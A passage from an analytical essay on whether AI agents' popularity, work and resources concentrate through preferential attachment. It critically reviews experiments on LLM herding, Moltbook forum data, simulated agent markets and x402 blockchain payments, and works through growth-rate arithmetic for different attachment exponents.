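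Popularity enters through the exposure rule. The program picks the more prominent type more often, then chooses uniformly among the agents of that type. At the default settings, a type with a share θ of all communication has about a

0.8θ + 0.1

chance of being picked, so a type with 70% of the communication gets picked 66% of the time. An individual agent's own record makes no difference beyond its contribution to its type's total.

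This rule can't sustain a lead on its own. In half of the steps, one side of every link is a newcomer, who is equally likely to be of either type. If the agents treated both types alike, a type with a share θ would on average receive 0.6θ + 0.2 of the next step's communication. At θ = 70% that is 62%, so the lead would fade. A lead can last only if the agents' decisions favor one type, an effect the exposure rule then magnifies. For example, if those decisions shifted four percentage points of each step's communication to one type, its share would settle at 60%, compared with 54% if the program picked both types equally often.

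Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that the two types' shares converge to a stable equilibrium. This is very different from one agent taking over, and the protocol prevents even one type from doing so. On average, a newcomer of a given type is the only recipient in an eighth of the steps and the only sender in another eighth. Since every step adds the same total amount of communication, neither type's long-run share of communication sent or received can fall below 12.5%, whatever the agents decide.

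The theorem also assumes that there is only one equilibrium. The appendix shows that this holds if a certain quantity is below 1, but at the default settings that quantity is at least 1.6. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee a single equilibrium for the networks in the experiments, though there may still be only one, as there is when agents treat both types alike.

Whether a dominant type is harmful depends on how reliable it is. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy weakened the dominant type's links, answers got modestly better if that type was the less reliable one and worse if it was the more reliable one.

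### Song recommendations in parallel worlds

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) showed agents how popular each option was. It adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people in separate groups could listen to unknown songs and download them. The new version used only the titles and lyrics of 48 songs, generated for the experiment so that they could not have been in the language models' training data. Each agent was a copy of one model with an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and recommended any number of them.

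For each of 13 models, Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 separate "worlds":

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw nothing of one another's choices.
- In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, every agent saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order.
- In eight strong-influence worlds, also of 720 agents each, the titles appeared in order of their recommendations.

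The independent world shows how appealing each song is to a given model. Every other world started from zero, so differences between parallel worlds show how much the outcome depends on chance and early choices. In total, 168,480 agents took part.

One of the two main measures, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's market share (its fraction of all recommendations) between two parallel worlds. Under strong influence it averaged 0.0239 across the models, which is larger than the average song's share of 0.0208. Multiplying unpredictability by 24, half the number of songs, gives the fraction of recommendations in one world that would have to move to other songs to match another world. This fraction was 57% under strong influence and about 7% without influence. Unpredictability was higher than in the human data for all 13 models under weak influence, and for ten of them under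 strong influence.

The other main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is a song's share in an influence world and q its share in the independent world. D is zero if the shares are identical. The models' average was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people, because D gives great weight to songs that almost nobody chose independently, and the models' independent choices were more lopsided than people's. A song that rises from a 2% share to 10% adds about 0.16 to D, while one that rises to 10% from no recommendations adds about 0.7, even after the small correction that Hashemi and colleagues make to avoid dividing by zero.

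Their supplementary measures gave more mixed results. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all songs have equal shares to nearly 1 when one song has everything. The table separates reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, from the others.

| | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in Gini coefficient, weak influence | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
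| Rise in Gini coefficient, strong influence | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with independent shares, weak influence | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with independent shares, strong influence | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of first 30 choosers with later ones, weak influence | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Correlation of first 30 choosers with later ones, strong influence | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

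Under strong influence, reasoning models stayed closer to their independent choices than people did, and inequality rose less. The clearest difference from people (fifth row) is that when the list order was random, the first 30 agents' choices were a good guide to later ones, while the first 30 people's choices were a poor one.

People's choices also moved closer to the independent ranking over time. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history in half and compared each half with that ranking. The second half was closer in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Among the models, the change went in both directions and averaged about zero under strong influence.

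More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85. The highest-scoring model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may herd even less. However, the more capable models did not reliably correct themselves either.

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the human comparison is only a rough guide. People heard the music and chose how many songs to try. They also strongly favoured songs near the top of the list, while most of the models did not. Part of the human response to strong influence was therefore probably a response to position.

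### Do choices rise more than in proportion?

The set of songs is fixed, so a linear kernel would turn early luck into lasting differences in market share, and a superlinear one would keep widening those differences. Hashemi and colleagues don't estimate how the chance of choosing a song changes with its market share, and their correlations cannot show it. A song well ahead after 30 agents gains later recommendations faster than the others whether γ is 1/2, 1 or 1.5, so the correlation can be high at any of these exponents.

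A linear kernel could produce about as much concentration as was observed. Suppose there are 48 equally appealing songs, each with a weight equal to its number of recommendations plus 0.2, so that a song with none still has a chance. If the first 30 agents recommend four songs each, a rough calculation gives an eventual Gini coefficient of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.96 between early and later shares. The averages over the 13 models under strong influence were 0.79 and 0.91. This match shows only that the averages don't require a superlinear kernel. It isn't evidence that the kernel is linear, because I chose the constant 0.2 as an example and didn't measure it.

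Some models may well have a steeper kernel. For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the correlation between early and later shares was 0.998, but the correlation with independent shares was only 0.12. The simplest explanation is that nearly every agent picked the songs at the top of the list almost from the start, much like the greedy choosers in the single-choice experiments.

Popularity could also affect recommendations at two steps, because agents saw the counts both when they picked titles and when they decided whether to recommend them. The probabilities of the two steps multiply, so their exponents add. If the chance of picking a song rose as the 0.7th power of its count and the chance of recommending it as the 0.5th power, the combined kernel would have γ = 1.2, which is superlinear even though each step is sublinear. This scaling could not continue indefinitely, since the chance of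 a recommendation can't exceed 100%.

The design also limits the share of recommendations that one song can receive. An agent can recommend each song only once, so if every agent recommends all four songs that it reads, no song can have more than 25% of the total. Even at maximum concentration, the recommendations would then be split among four songs. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, divergence fell in all 13 models but remained substantial.

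### Intellectual elites

Agents that solve a problem together also choose which earlier work to build on. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. Within a group, every agent used the same model, prompt and tools. The experimenters varied who could communicate with whom, for example by arranging agents in a chain or connecting all of them to a central agent.

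Venkatesh and Cui broke the work down into claims, the intermediate results that agents produce. An agent can revise a claim, contradict it, merge it with others or delegate part of the work that follows from it. A claim and everything that descends from it form a cascade. Cascade sizes had a heavy tail with a cutoff, and the fitted tail exponent for total activity was 2.22. Venkatesh and Cui state that their exponents stay between 2 and 3 across settings, but their breakdown by task and layout ranges from 1.82 to 3.07.

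To explain the tail, they propose that agents return to a claim with probability proportional to a power of its past activity. This is the usual kernel A_k = k^γ, with claims in place of nodes. They estimate the exponent from how much more often agents build on active claims than they would if activity made no difference. The estimate is positive, and the effect is stronger in larger groups and in layouts such as the star, where one agent connects to all the others.

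A positive exponent means that agents return more often to active claims, but it doesn't identify the regime, since both sublinear (γ = 0.5) and superlinear (γ = 1.5) exponents are positive. Venkatesh and Cui write that their rule by itself produces scale-free patterns, but in the basic growth process that holds only at γ = 1. They also report that the effect levels off for the most active claims, so a single exponent is unlikely to describe the whole kernel.

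As in human networks, quality could explain part of the estimate, because agents would often return to a claim that many subtasks depend on even if they ignored past activity.

The "elites" are agents that produce a disproportionate share of the claims. In large groups, the most productive tenth of active agents did up to about 34% of the work, well above an equal share but far from a monopoly. In a closed group where everyone starts with one unit, a linear kernel gives the top tenth about 33%. In a growing network, the top tenth of nodes has 40% of the link ends under the linear kernel and 26% even under uniform choice. The 34% figure is therefore weak evidence for any particular kernel. It also measures how much agents produce, not how much attention or resources others give them.

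Across settings, the estimated exponent and the top tenth's share were correlated at 0.97. Venkatesh and Cui take this as evidence that the concentration on claims creates the elites. But the layout of the group could cause both. In a star, the central agent handles much of the communication, and the other agents can build only on the claims it passes on.

The largest cascades grew roughly as N^0.85, where N is the number of agents in the group. A group of 512 agents has 64 times as many agents as a group of eight, but by this scaling its largest cascade is only about 34 times as large. If total activity grows in proportion to the number of agents, the largest cascade's share of that activity falls by almost half between these two sizes. Under condensation, the share would level off above zero.

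Venkatesh and Cui also found that agents in large cascades kept adding branches but seldom merged them. The ratio of merging to branching fell from 0.21 in small cascades and groups to 0.07 in the largest. They tested an intervention that made agents merge existing work before adding more when branching got too far ahead. Success rates rose 2% to 12% in relative terms, most for planning tasks in densely connected groups, and the top agents' share of the work fell. This is good evidence that poor integration hurts performance. It doesn't directly test whether past activity attracts more activity, because the intervention changed what agents did with a claim rather than what made them choose it.

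### Votes and comments on Moltbook

In these experiments, researchers controlled which agents took part and what they saw. Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, while humans are meant only to watch. By 2 February the site claimed more than 1.5 million registered agents, though far fewer ever posted or commented.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analysed its first three and a half days. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, covered twelve days. (This is a different Price from the author of the 1976 theory of citations.)

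| | Holtz | Price and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 27–31 January | 28 January–8 February |
| Active accounts | 6,159 | 15,083 |
| Posts | 13,875 | 20,040 |
| Comments | 115,031 | 192,410, direct replies to posts only |
| Maximum comments collected per post | 1,000 | 100 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.839 for posts and comments made | 0.601 for posts made, 0.992 for upvotes received |
| Share of links that go both ways | 20% | about 1% |

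The second data set covers more than eight extra days but has only about 6,000 more posts. Either activity fell sharply after the first burst or the collection missed many posts, which Price and colleagues warn can happen at busy times.

Upvotes were extremely concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992. The coefficient would be the same if 0.8% of accounts shared all the upvotes equally and the rest had none. Posts were spread much more evenly across accounts, so posting volume can't fully explain the concentration of upvotes. But a few very good or widely shared posts could produce it without preferential attachment.

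In Holtz's data, incoming comments were spread more evenly than outgoing ones. The average account received comments from 11.7 others, and the median account from six. The average account also commented on posts by 11.7 others, but the median account commented on posts by only one. A few extremely active commenters therefore replied to a very large number of accounts, which spread incoming comments fairly widely. The typical post got its first comment within 24 seconds, and nearly 95% of posts got at least one. An agent that automatically comments on every new post does so regardless of popularity, so its comments push a measured kernel towards γ = 0.

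Comments and upvotes are both forms of attention, but on this evidence comments were spread widely while upvotes went to very few accounts. The comparison is imperfect because the figures come from different periods and samples. The limit of 100 comments per post in Price and colleagues' data also removes links from the posts that attracted the most attention, so their comment network understates the largest hubs. Holtz's higher limit affected only a few posts.

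### The advantage of arriving early

Price and colleagues found that accounts that joined early had substantially more upvotes, and they suggest that the rich were getting richer. But this comparison does not correct for how long each account had existed. An account that joined on the first of the twelve days had six times as long to collect upvotes as one that joined with two days left, so it would have six times as many even if both gained them at the same constant rate.

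Dividing each total by the number of days since the account joined would remove the simplest part of this advantage, but not all of it, because activity was so uneven. Holtz counted about 7,400 posts and 57,600 comments on 30 January alone, roughly half of everything in his data. An account that had already posted by that morning could benefit from the whole surge, unlike one that arrived two days later. Early accounts also had fewer rivals at first.

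Older nodes have an advantage even under uniform choice, so that advantage is not evidence of preferential attachment. A better test would compare accounts of the same age on the same day to see whether those with more upvotes gained new ones faster. It would also have to separate the effect of popularity from that of quality.

### Unequal attention without a lasting hub

Votes can be very unequal whether or not the same accounts stay on top. Suppose one account on Moltbook got every upvote for three and a half hours, then another account did, and so on for twelve days. About 82 accounts would have had a turn, and each would end up with 1.2% of all upvotes. Among the 10,191 accounts that posted, this gives a Gini coefficient of 0.992, the same as the measured value.

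The coefficient would also be 0.992 if one permanent leader held 99.2% of the upvotes and all the other accounts shared the rest equally. The figure is therefore compatible with both complete turnover at the top and near-total condensation. To tell them apart, we need the leader's share of upvotes and a record of who led each day.

Turnover is plausible on a forum because users vote for posts, and a new post starts with no votes even if its author is famous. Posts also age, as scientific papers do, though on a fast-moving forum this may take hours rather than years. Popularity may attract more votes to a post while it is new, but the author's advantage doesn't compound unless readers or the site's ranking favour the author's next post.

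Price and colleagues also report that the median time between a Moltbook account's first and last observed action was 2.48 minutes. Such short activity by the typical account makes a stable group of participants unlikely, but a small group of persistent accounts could still have dominated throughout. The totals in the two papers cover whole periods, so they don't show whether any account remained a hub.

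Centrality rankings don't settle the question either. Price and colleagues linked accounts that had posted in the same community, and the ten best-connected accounts in that network had centrality scores within 2% of one another. Most of these links arose without any agent choosing them, because posting in one very large general community connected an account to thousands of others. In the comment network, the accounts that commented widely were mostly not the ones that attracted comments, so "central" could refer to either group.

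In any case, twelve days would be too short to show that a leader was permanent, because the rules, users and ranking method of a forum growing this quickly may soon change.

### Who is behind the accounts

The figures for Moltbook may not describe autonomous agents. Price and colleagues cite reports of a security flaw and of weak or absent checks on whether an agent or a person ran an account. People also write instructions for their agents, and some may have told their agents what to post or whom to support. Holtz could not verify that all the content came from autonomous agents.

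One person can have many accounts, as with Bitcoin addresses. In the network of shared communities, Price and colleagues found a tight group of 14 accounts that all promoted a cryptocurrency called Nano. If accounts like these had the same owner, that owner could use some to upvote others, and the upvotes would look like independent support. The site's public data give only the number of votes, not who cast them, so nobody can use them to check this.

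Duplicated messages also distort the evidence. Holtz found that 34.1% of all posts and comments were exact copies of other messages, and the most common one appeared 2,623 times. Several of the most frequent messages advertised cryptocurrencies. If one program leaves the same comment under a thousand posts, a network analysis counts up to a thousand links for a single decision, much as happened with large Bitcoin payments.

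Removing the duplicates would help, but it might also remove genuine agent behaviour. Language models can fall into repetitive loops without anyone telling them to, and agents running on the same model may independently produce identical text. An analysis should therefore report results with and without duplicates.

### What records a kernel would require

Of these studies, only Venkatesh and Cui's fits an attachment exponent to a record of individual events, and that exponent describes how activity accumulates on claims rather than agents. None of the others reports a kernel estimated link by link.

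The song experiment has the best data for estimating γ. It recorded what each agent saw, including the count beside each song, and which songs the agent picked. The independent world provides a separate measure of each song's appeal. Researchers could give song i the weight q_i(n_i + c)^γ, where q_i is its independent appeal, n_i its current count and c a small constant, and find the γ that makes the observed choices most probable. They could do this separately for picking and recommending, and check whether γ stays the same at high counts.

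The exposure rule in the collaboration networks is known exactly, but within each type it ignores an agent's record. An experiment on popularity would have to show agents how many links their potential partners have, or vary how often the program presents well-connected agents.

Moltbook's comments record who replied to whom and when, so they could support a direct estimate too. The main missing information is what the commenters saw. If the site placed popular posts at the top of its feed, the estimate would reflect both the feed's ranking and the agents' own preferences. Researchers could separate the two by having an agent repeatedly download the feed and record the order of the posts, or by asking the site to show some agents the posts in random order.

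## Which kernel fits AI agents acquiring resources

Agents can spend money, computing power and paid work, lose them, or use them to earn more, which they can't do with votes or comments. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of γ for any resource that AI agents hold. The case for condensation therefore has to rest on an argument with five premises:

1. What an agent gains depends on what it already holds.
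2. Its gains rise more than in proportion to its holdings.
3. They keep doing so at every size that matters.
4. Agents keep their holdings from one contest to the next.
5. All agents compete for a single stream of resources.

If all five premises hold, one agent, or the company that runs it, ends up with nearly all the resources. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which premise fails.

### From kernels to growth rates

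A kernel can also describe how fast an agent's holdings grow. If an agent that holds x units gains x^γ units per unit of time, its holdings follow dx/dt = x^γ. The table gives the solution for an agent that starts with one unit.

| γ | Holdings at time t | At t = 1 | At t = 1.9 | Each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.3 | 3.8 | takes 41% longer |
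| 1 | e^t | 2.7 | 6.7 | takes equally long |
| 3/2 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | 400 | takes 29% less time |

Growth is polynomial for γ below 1 and exponential at γ = 1. For γ above 1, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that resources would become infinite at a finite time, here t = 2. A real agent runs out of customers or chips before then. In a contest for a limited stream, the same acceleration lets one competitor take almost every later unit.

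Exponential growth by itself doesn't concentrate resources. If every agent doubles its holdings each year, their shares stay the same. Larger agents having shorter doubling times than smaller ones of the same quality would be a sign of a superlinear kernel.

### Does having more bring in more?

Rich agents may earn more because they are better at earning. The cleanest way to rule out this explanation is to give money to agents at random. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) did this in a simulated lakeside district in Nepal. One hundred language model agents worked shifts, bought food and in some cases ran businesses, while the program tracked every rupee. In one set of runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each.

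Thirteen simulated days later, the recipients still held 96.7% of the extra money. They had spent 3% to 4% of it by two estimates, neither clearly different from zero, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. The gap between recipients and the other agents shrank slightly, whereas it should have widened if gains rose with holdings. For these agents γ was therefore close to 0, at least over two weeks and for a gift of this size. The town itself may explain this result, since the agents had no obvious way to turn savings into income there.

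The town's stable wealth rankings don't necessarily indicate an entrenched elite, because ranks also stay stable when nobody's wealth changes much. The correlation between agents' starting and final wealth ranks was 0.964 after two weeks, 0.832 after 12 weeks (in four runs) and 0.752 after 26 weeks (in a single run). During the 26-week run, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.674 to 0.643. Concentration was more likely to build up in the businesses. When Regmi and colleagues raised tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times while wages hardly changed, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%.

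Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied groups of six initially identical agents that competed for three paid tasks a day. In some groups the agents elected one member to assign the tasks. In others they held the same elections, but the program assigned the tasks at random. On 26% of days, elected allocators favoured agents who had so far received less work, and on 13% they favoured agents who had received more. Under random assignment the figures were 30% and 16%, almost the same ratio. Past access to work therefore seems to have had little effect on later access.

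Inequality was nevertheless 0.085 higher with elected allocators. Zhang and Shang measured it as the average of the Gini coefficients for tasks and for energy, the currency in which agents earned and paid. Most of the increase was in energy, and they counted dead agents as having none, so part of it may reflect who survived. The result only just met the significance threshold they had set in advance. It suggests that control over the allocation of work can create inequality even when having more doesn't help an agent gain more.

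If gains don't depend on holdings at all, equally good competitors end up with equal shares. Unequal competitors end up with shares proportional to their quality, so an agent twice as good as its only rival gets two thirds of the total.

### More than in proportion

A larger agent may earn more in total without earning more per unit held, because it usually takes the best opportunities first and later ones return less. Gabel and Redner's bound also makes superlinear gains unlikely when agents find partners through referrals, but not when they choose from a ranking of the most popular suppliers.

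However, two weak effects can add up to a strong one. Suppose an agent with ten times the budget runs ten times as many copies of itself and improves their shared software, so that each copy earns 26% more. Its income is then 12.6 times as high, so γ = 1.1. If the extra copies also compete for the same customers and push the pay per job down by 37%, its income is only 7.9 times as high, and γ = 0.9. Nobody knows which effect is larger for real agents, and the answer probably differs between markets.

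If γ is exactly 1, the leader's share shrinks as newcomers join, but in a closed group early luck permanently affects the shares. If γ is below 1, the shares of equally good competitors even out.

### A kernel that changes with size

A measured exponent applies to the sizes that agents have reached so far. For example, the kernel A_k = k + 0.01k^1.5 adds a superlinear term with a small coefficient to a linear term.

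| Units held, k | Linear term | Superlinear term | Exponent at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 316 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1.45 |

The two terms are equal at 10,000 units. Under purely linear growth, a leader would reach that size after about 50 million arrivals, by the same estimate that gave the leader 1,400 links among a million nodes. An exponent fitted to agents with between 1 and 100 units would be 1.02, which no existing method could reliably distinguish from 1. After 100,000 arrivals, the leader would have roughly 580 links, compared with 450 under linear growth, and chance alone often produces a larger difference.

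The leader actually reaches 10,000 links earlier than the linear estimate implies, because the extra term helps it along the way. The total weight is at first about 2.05 per node, so in a network of N nodes the leader's chance of getting the next link is

k(1 + 0.01√k)/(2.05N).

This exceeds its share of links, about k/N, once k passes roughly 11,000, so its share falls until then and rises afterwards. In a rough calculation that ignores chance and rival hubs, the leader has 10,000 links, or 0.2% of the total, after about 5 million arrivals. After about 70 million arrivals it has 8% of all links, its weight equals that of all other nodes combined, and it gets half of the new links. Someone who watched the leader's share fall over the first 5 million arrivals would have no obvious reason to expect this.

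Krapivsky and Krioukov (2008), in *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment*, found a real case of such a delay. A model by Zhou and Mondragón closely reproduces the structure of the internet, including its power law, although its kernel has γ of about 1.15 and should produce a few giant hubs and little else. With two links per newcomer, the fraction of nodes with three links should eventually become negligible, but Krapivsky and Krioukov calculated that the network needs about 10^17 nodes before that fraction falls to 1%. The internet had about 10,000 nodes at the level they studied. More links per newcomer delay the change further.

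Conversely, early data can suggest a monopoly that won't last. Suppose an agent's weight is k^1.5 until it has 100 units and then stays at 1,000, perhaps because it can't serve more customers. In a network of 100 nodes where one leader is linked to all the others, the leader gets 91% of new links. But the leader's weight soon stops growing, while every new node adds to the total weight of the others. The leader can hold at most about 70% of all links when the network has 1,000 nodes, 24% at 10,000 and 0.7% at a million.

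If the kernel instead becomes linear above 100 units, with a weight of 10k, the early advantage lasts. The leader's share settles at just under 90% and then falls so slowly that the result is practically a permanent monopoly. To predict whether a lead will last, we therefore need to know whether the largest agents can still grow in proportion to their size, not just that a superlinear kernel flattens out.

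### Holdings that run out

Agents have to pay for computing power, their equipment wears out, and they lose customers. In Zhang and Shang's groups of agents, each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day, plus a small amount for every call to its language model. At the average rate of calls, an agent without income ran out of energy in about eight days, so an early lead soon disappeared unless the agent kept getting new work.

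Such losses can produce a monopoly where permanent holdings would not. Suppose two agents hold 500 units each, and at every step one random unit expires and a new one goes to either agent in proportion to its holdings. Because γ = 1, neither agent gains on average. But the total stays at 1,000, so each new unit moves the shares as much as the last one did, and the shares keep drifting until one agent has no units left. This takes about 690,000 steps on average, according to a formula from population genetics, where the same model describes the random loss of gene variants. With only ten units in total, such as ten long-term contracts, it takes about 60 steps.

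Losses do prevent a lasting monopoly if the leader disappears or each contest starts from zero, as when each new post on a forum starts without votes. One agent can then win nearly everything, but only for a while. Replacing a language model with a newer version may not have this effect, because the money, customers and contracts usually belong to the company that runs the agent, which can pass them on to the new version.

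### One stream or many

Translation, coding and freight booking may need different skills and have different customers. Suppose there are 64 such streams of work, each with a superlinear kernel and the same 100 equally good agents. One agent comes to monopolize each stream, but chance decides which one, so about 47 different agents end up with at least one monopoly. The most successful agent typically wins three streams, or about 5% of the total.

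Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, tested the effect of job variety on a simulated platform called AI-Work. With a hundred agents choosing their actions at random, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, because agents had a separate reputation for each type. The average of 0.70 doesn't show that one agent can dominate the entire market when there is a single type, as Chiu and colleagues write. The coefficient would also be 0.70 if 30 of the 100 agents shared all the work equally, and a complete monopoly would give 0.99.

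Separate streams protect against a general monopoly only if success in one doesn't help in another. A reputation as a translator may be of little use in freight, but money and computing power are useful in both. An agent that dominates one market can use its money to subsidize low prices in the next, so the two streams are no longer separate.

### Being chosen as a supplier

The kernel for winning customers depends on how buyers find suppliers and how much business a supplier can handle. It is sublinear if popular suppliers fill up or raise their prices, and roughly linear if buyers follow referrals from other buyers. It can be superlinear if buyers choose from the top of a list sorted by popularity, at least until the top suppliers run out of capacity.

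In the experiments where language models picked whom to link to, popularity mattered most when the prompt contained little other information. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gave the agents more information in a simulated freight market. Fifty shippers, run by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. They saw prices and reliability scores and ranked their top three companies. Each load went to the highest-ranked company that still had room.

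On the first day, in one fixed market, up to 38 of the 50 shippers that ran on OpenAI's models wanted the same company. The models from Anthropic and Google also chose it most often. The agents couldn't have been following one another, because none had chosen yet. They responded in the same way to the same information, so the concentration came from the company's apparent quality. A snapshot of those choices would look like condensation even though there had been no feedback.

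Limited capacity and rising prices then spread the work among companies. The largest company could carry 70 tons a day and the expected demand was about 800 tons, so no company could serve more than about 9% of it. Companies raised their prices when they had to turn loads away. One that received requests for ten times its capacity would raise its price by 90% overnight, up to a fixed maximum. Shippers then tried newcomers without ratings, which gave the newcomers a chance to earn them.

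Showing shippers how much capacity each company had left reduced concentration by a third, but showing them how popular each was had no clearly detectable effect. Longer lists of candidates increased concentration for two of the three families of models, mostly between 10 and 15 candidates, but it stayed the same for Anthropic's models. In this market, the kernel seems to have been flat or even falling for the busiest companies. Ezaki and colleagues' capacity limits are realistic for trucks but less so for software, which can serve many customers at once if its owner can pay for the computing power.

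Other simulated markets had different outcomes. In *Market-Bench* (2026), a trading competition between language models, the wealth Gini coefficient rose from 0.07 to 0.21 and the share of the top four from 23% to 33%, with several winners sharing the market. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents bought services from experts who knew better than the buyers what the buyers needed, as with car repairs. Single experts attracted the vast majority of customers, and the market was more concentrated than with human participants. But the buyers seem to have focused mostly on prices. If the leading expert led because it was cheap, a cheaper one could presumably replace it, however many customers the leader already had.

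### Payments between agents

The largest record of agents paying for services comes from x402, a payment protocol. A program that wants data or computing power signs a payment in digital dollars, and an intermediary records it on a public blockchain and pays the transaction fee. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million such payments, worth $44.1 million, on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026. The Gini coefficients for payments sent, payments received and value all exceeded 0.98, and three recipients got more than half of the payments. The network consists largely of hubs that are each paid by many addresses and have almost no payers in common.

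Most of this activity probably isn't trade, even though it looks like condensation onto a few hubs. Ling and colleagues traced the flow of money and found that 21% of the payments provably served no economic purpose, mainly because three wallets had paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked addresses. In one group, a single funder sent money to 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to one hub, and the hub returned 98% of the money to the funder.

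As with the duplicated comments on Moltbook, one operator's decision can appear here as millions of links, even though no agent has compared the hub with an alternative. Ling and colleagues do not treat the stars as proof of manipulation, because an ordinary online service also has many customers who pay it and never each other. They can only say that the value of independent trade was between $188,000 and $20.3 million.

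The busiest addresses also changed as operators started and stopped their campaigns. The three wallets that paid themselves all stopped within two seconds of one another. Payments fell sharply on 1 January 2026, the day the main facilitator began charging for them. A kernel fitted to the whole period would combine several campaigns.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, give a more favourable picture. Over 30 days in the summer of 2026, they counted 11.64 million payments on Base, averaging 5.5 cents, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers, and they describe an active market with a broad base of sellers. Their method confirms that each payment happened but doesn't test whether the same operator controls both buyer and seller. The average of 138 payments per seller is also compatible with almost any distribution, from equal shares to one seller receiving nearly all the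 payments.

The two studies may have counted some of the same artificial traffic. Ling and colleagues found that a single pair of addresses added about 395,000 payments a day when it became active on 9 June. Jin and colleagues counted 388,000 payments a day in total, so if that pair was still active in July, it could account for most of their figure.

### Reinvesting in compute and copies

An agent that earns money can rent more computing power and run more copies of itself. If each copy earns the same, income is proportional to the number of copies, so γ = 1 and holdings grow exponentially. If pay per job falls as the agent adds copies, the kernel becomes sublinear. Bulk discounts or software improvements that benefit every copy can make it superlinear. None of the simulations described here lets agents buy computing power with their earnings and then measures what they earn from it.

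AI-Work covers part of this question because agents in it can do several jobs at once. When Chiu and colleagues raised the number of jobs an agent could do at once, the agents with the best reputations took more of the market. But this limit was a fixed setting that agents couldn't pay to raise. Agents could also skip a round of bidding to train a skill, but the returns to training were sublinear by design, because each session removed a tenth of the remaining gap to perfect skill.

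Chiu and colleagues also let eight language models compete with two simple programs. GPT-OSS-120B had the largest market share, 15.0%, followed by GPT-5 with 14.2%. Each agent could take at most three of the 16 jobs in a round, so no agent's share could exceed about 19% if all the jobs were filled. The leaders were not far from that limit, and we can't tell from these results what shares they would have had without it.

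A betting market shows how reinvestment can produce a monopoly without a superlinear kernel. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents with information of different quality bet against one another for 40 rounds. The best-informed agent ended up with at least 99.9% of the wealth in every run. An agent that bets a fixed fraction of its money gains in proportion to what it has, so the kernel is linear (γ = 1). If two such agents start with equal wealth, and better information makes the ratio of one's wealth to the other's grow 19% per round, the better-informed agent holds 99.9% of their combined wealth after 40 rounds.

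The winner in such a market is predictable, and a better-informed newcomer can always replace it, which is not the case under a superlinear kernel. This kind of monopoly seems more plausible for AI agents than one that depends on γ above 1, because it needs only reinvestment and a lasting difference in quality. But the betting market is an extreme case, since every agent's gain there was another's loss.

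Copies also make it unclear who the competitors are. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, types of agent became prominent, rather than single agents. If customers prefer a certain model, a thousand copies with equal incomes may all be earning for the same company, and statistics for individual agents would then show perfect equality even though one company receives all the income.

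### Reputation and rankings

The effect of reputation depends on whether buyers see an average or a total. An average rating has a maximum, so the advantage it gives soon levels off. AI-Work uses an average that gives more weight to recent jobs. With the settings Chiu and colleagues used to check their market, and a starting reputation of 0.5 out of 1, a newcomer reaches 0.89 after five perfect jobs, while an agent with a thousand perfect jobs has 0.93. Under the platform's scoring formula, the newcomer can make up that difference by charging about 7% less. The kernel is therefore steep for the first few jobs and almost flat after that.

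A total has no such limit. Public indices rank x402 services by the number of completed payments, so the busiest services appear at the top and may attract more customers. If agents choose from the top of these lists, the kernel could be superlinear. Operators can also inflate a total cheaply. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments cost about $356,000 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid those fees.

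It is unclear whether agents use reputation much at present. A shared register called EIP-8004 gives agents an identity that others can attach feedback to. Jin and colleagues found 238,206 registered identities on BNB Smart Chain, the blockchain with the most, but only 11,705 pieces of feedback, so at least 95% of those identities had none. Identities on Base averaged about ten pieces each, though a few agents may have received most of them.

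### Rewards proportional to stake

Proof-of-stake protocols set γ to 1 in their rules, so staking is the only one of the four channels with a known exponent. That exponent applies to AI agents as well as people if they stake their coins and reinvest the rewards. An agent that spends its rewards grows more slowly, and if large holders spend a larger fraction than small ones, the effective kernel is sublinear.

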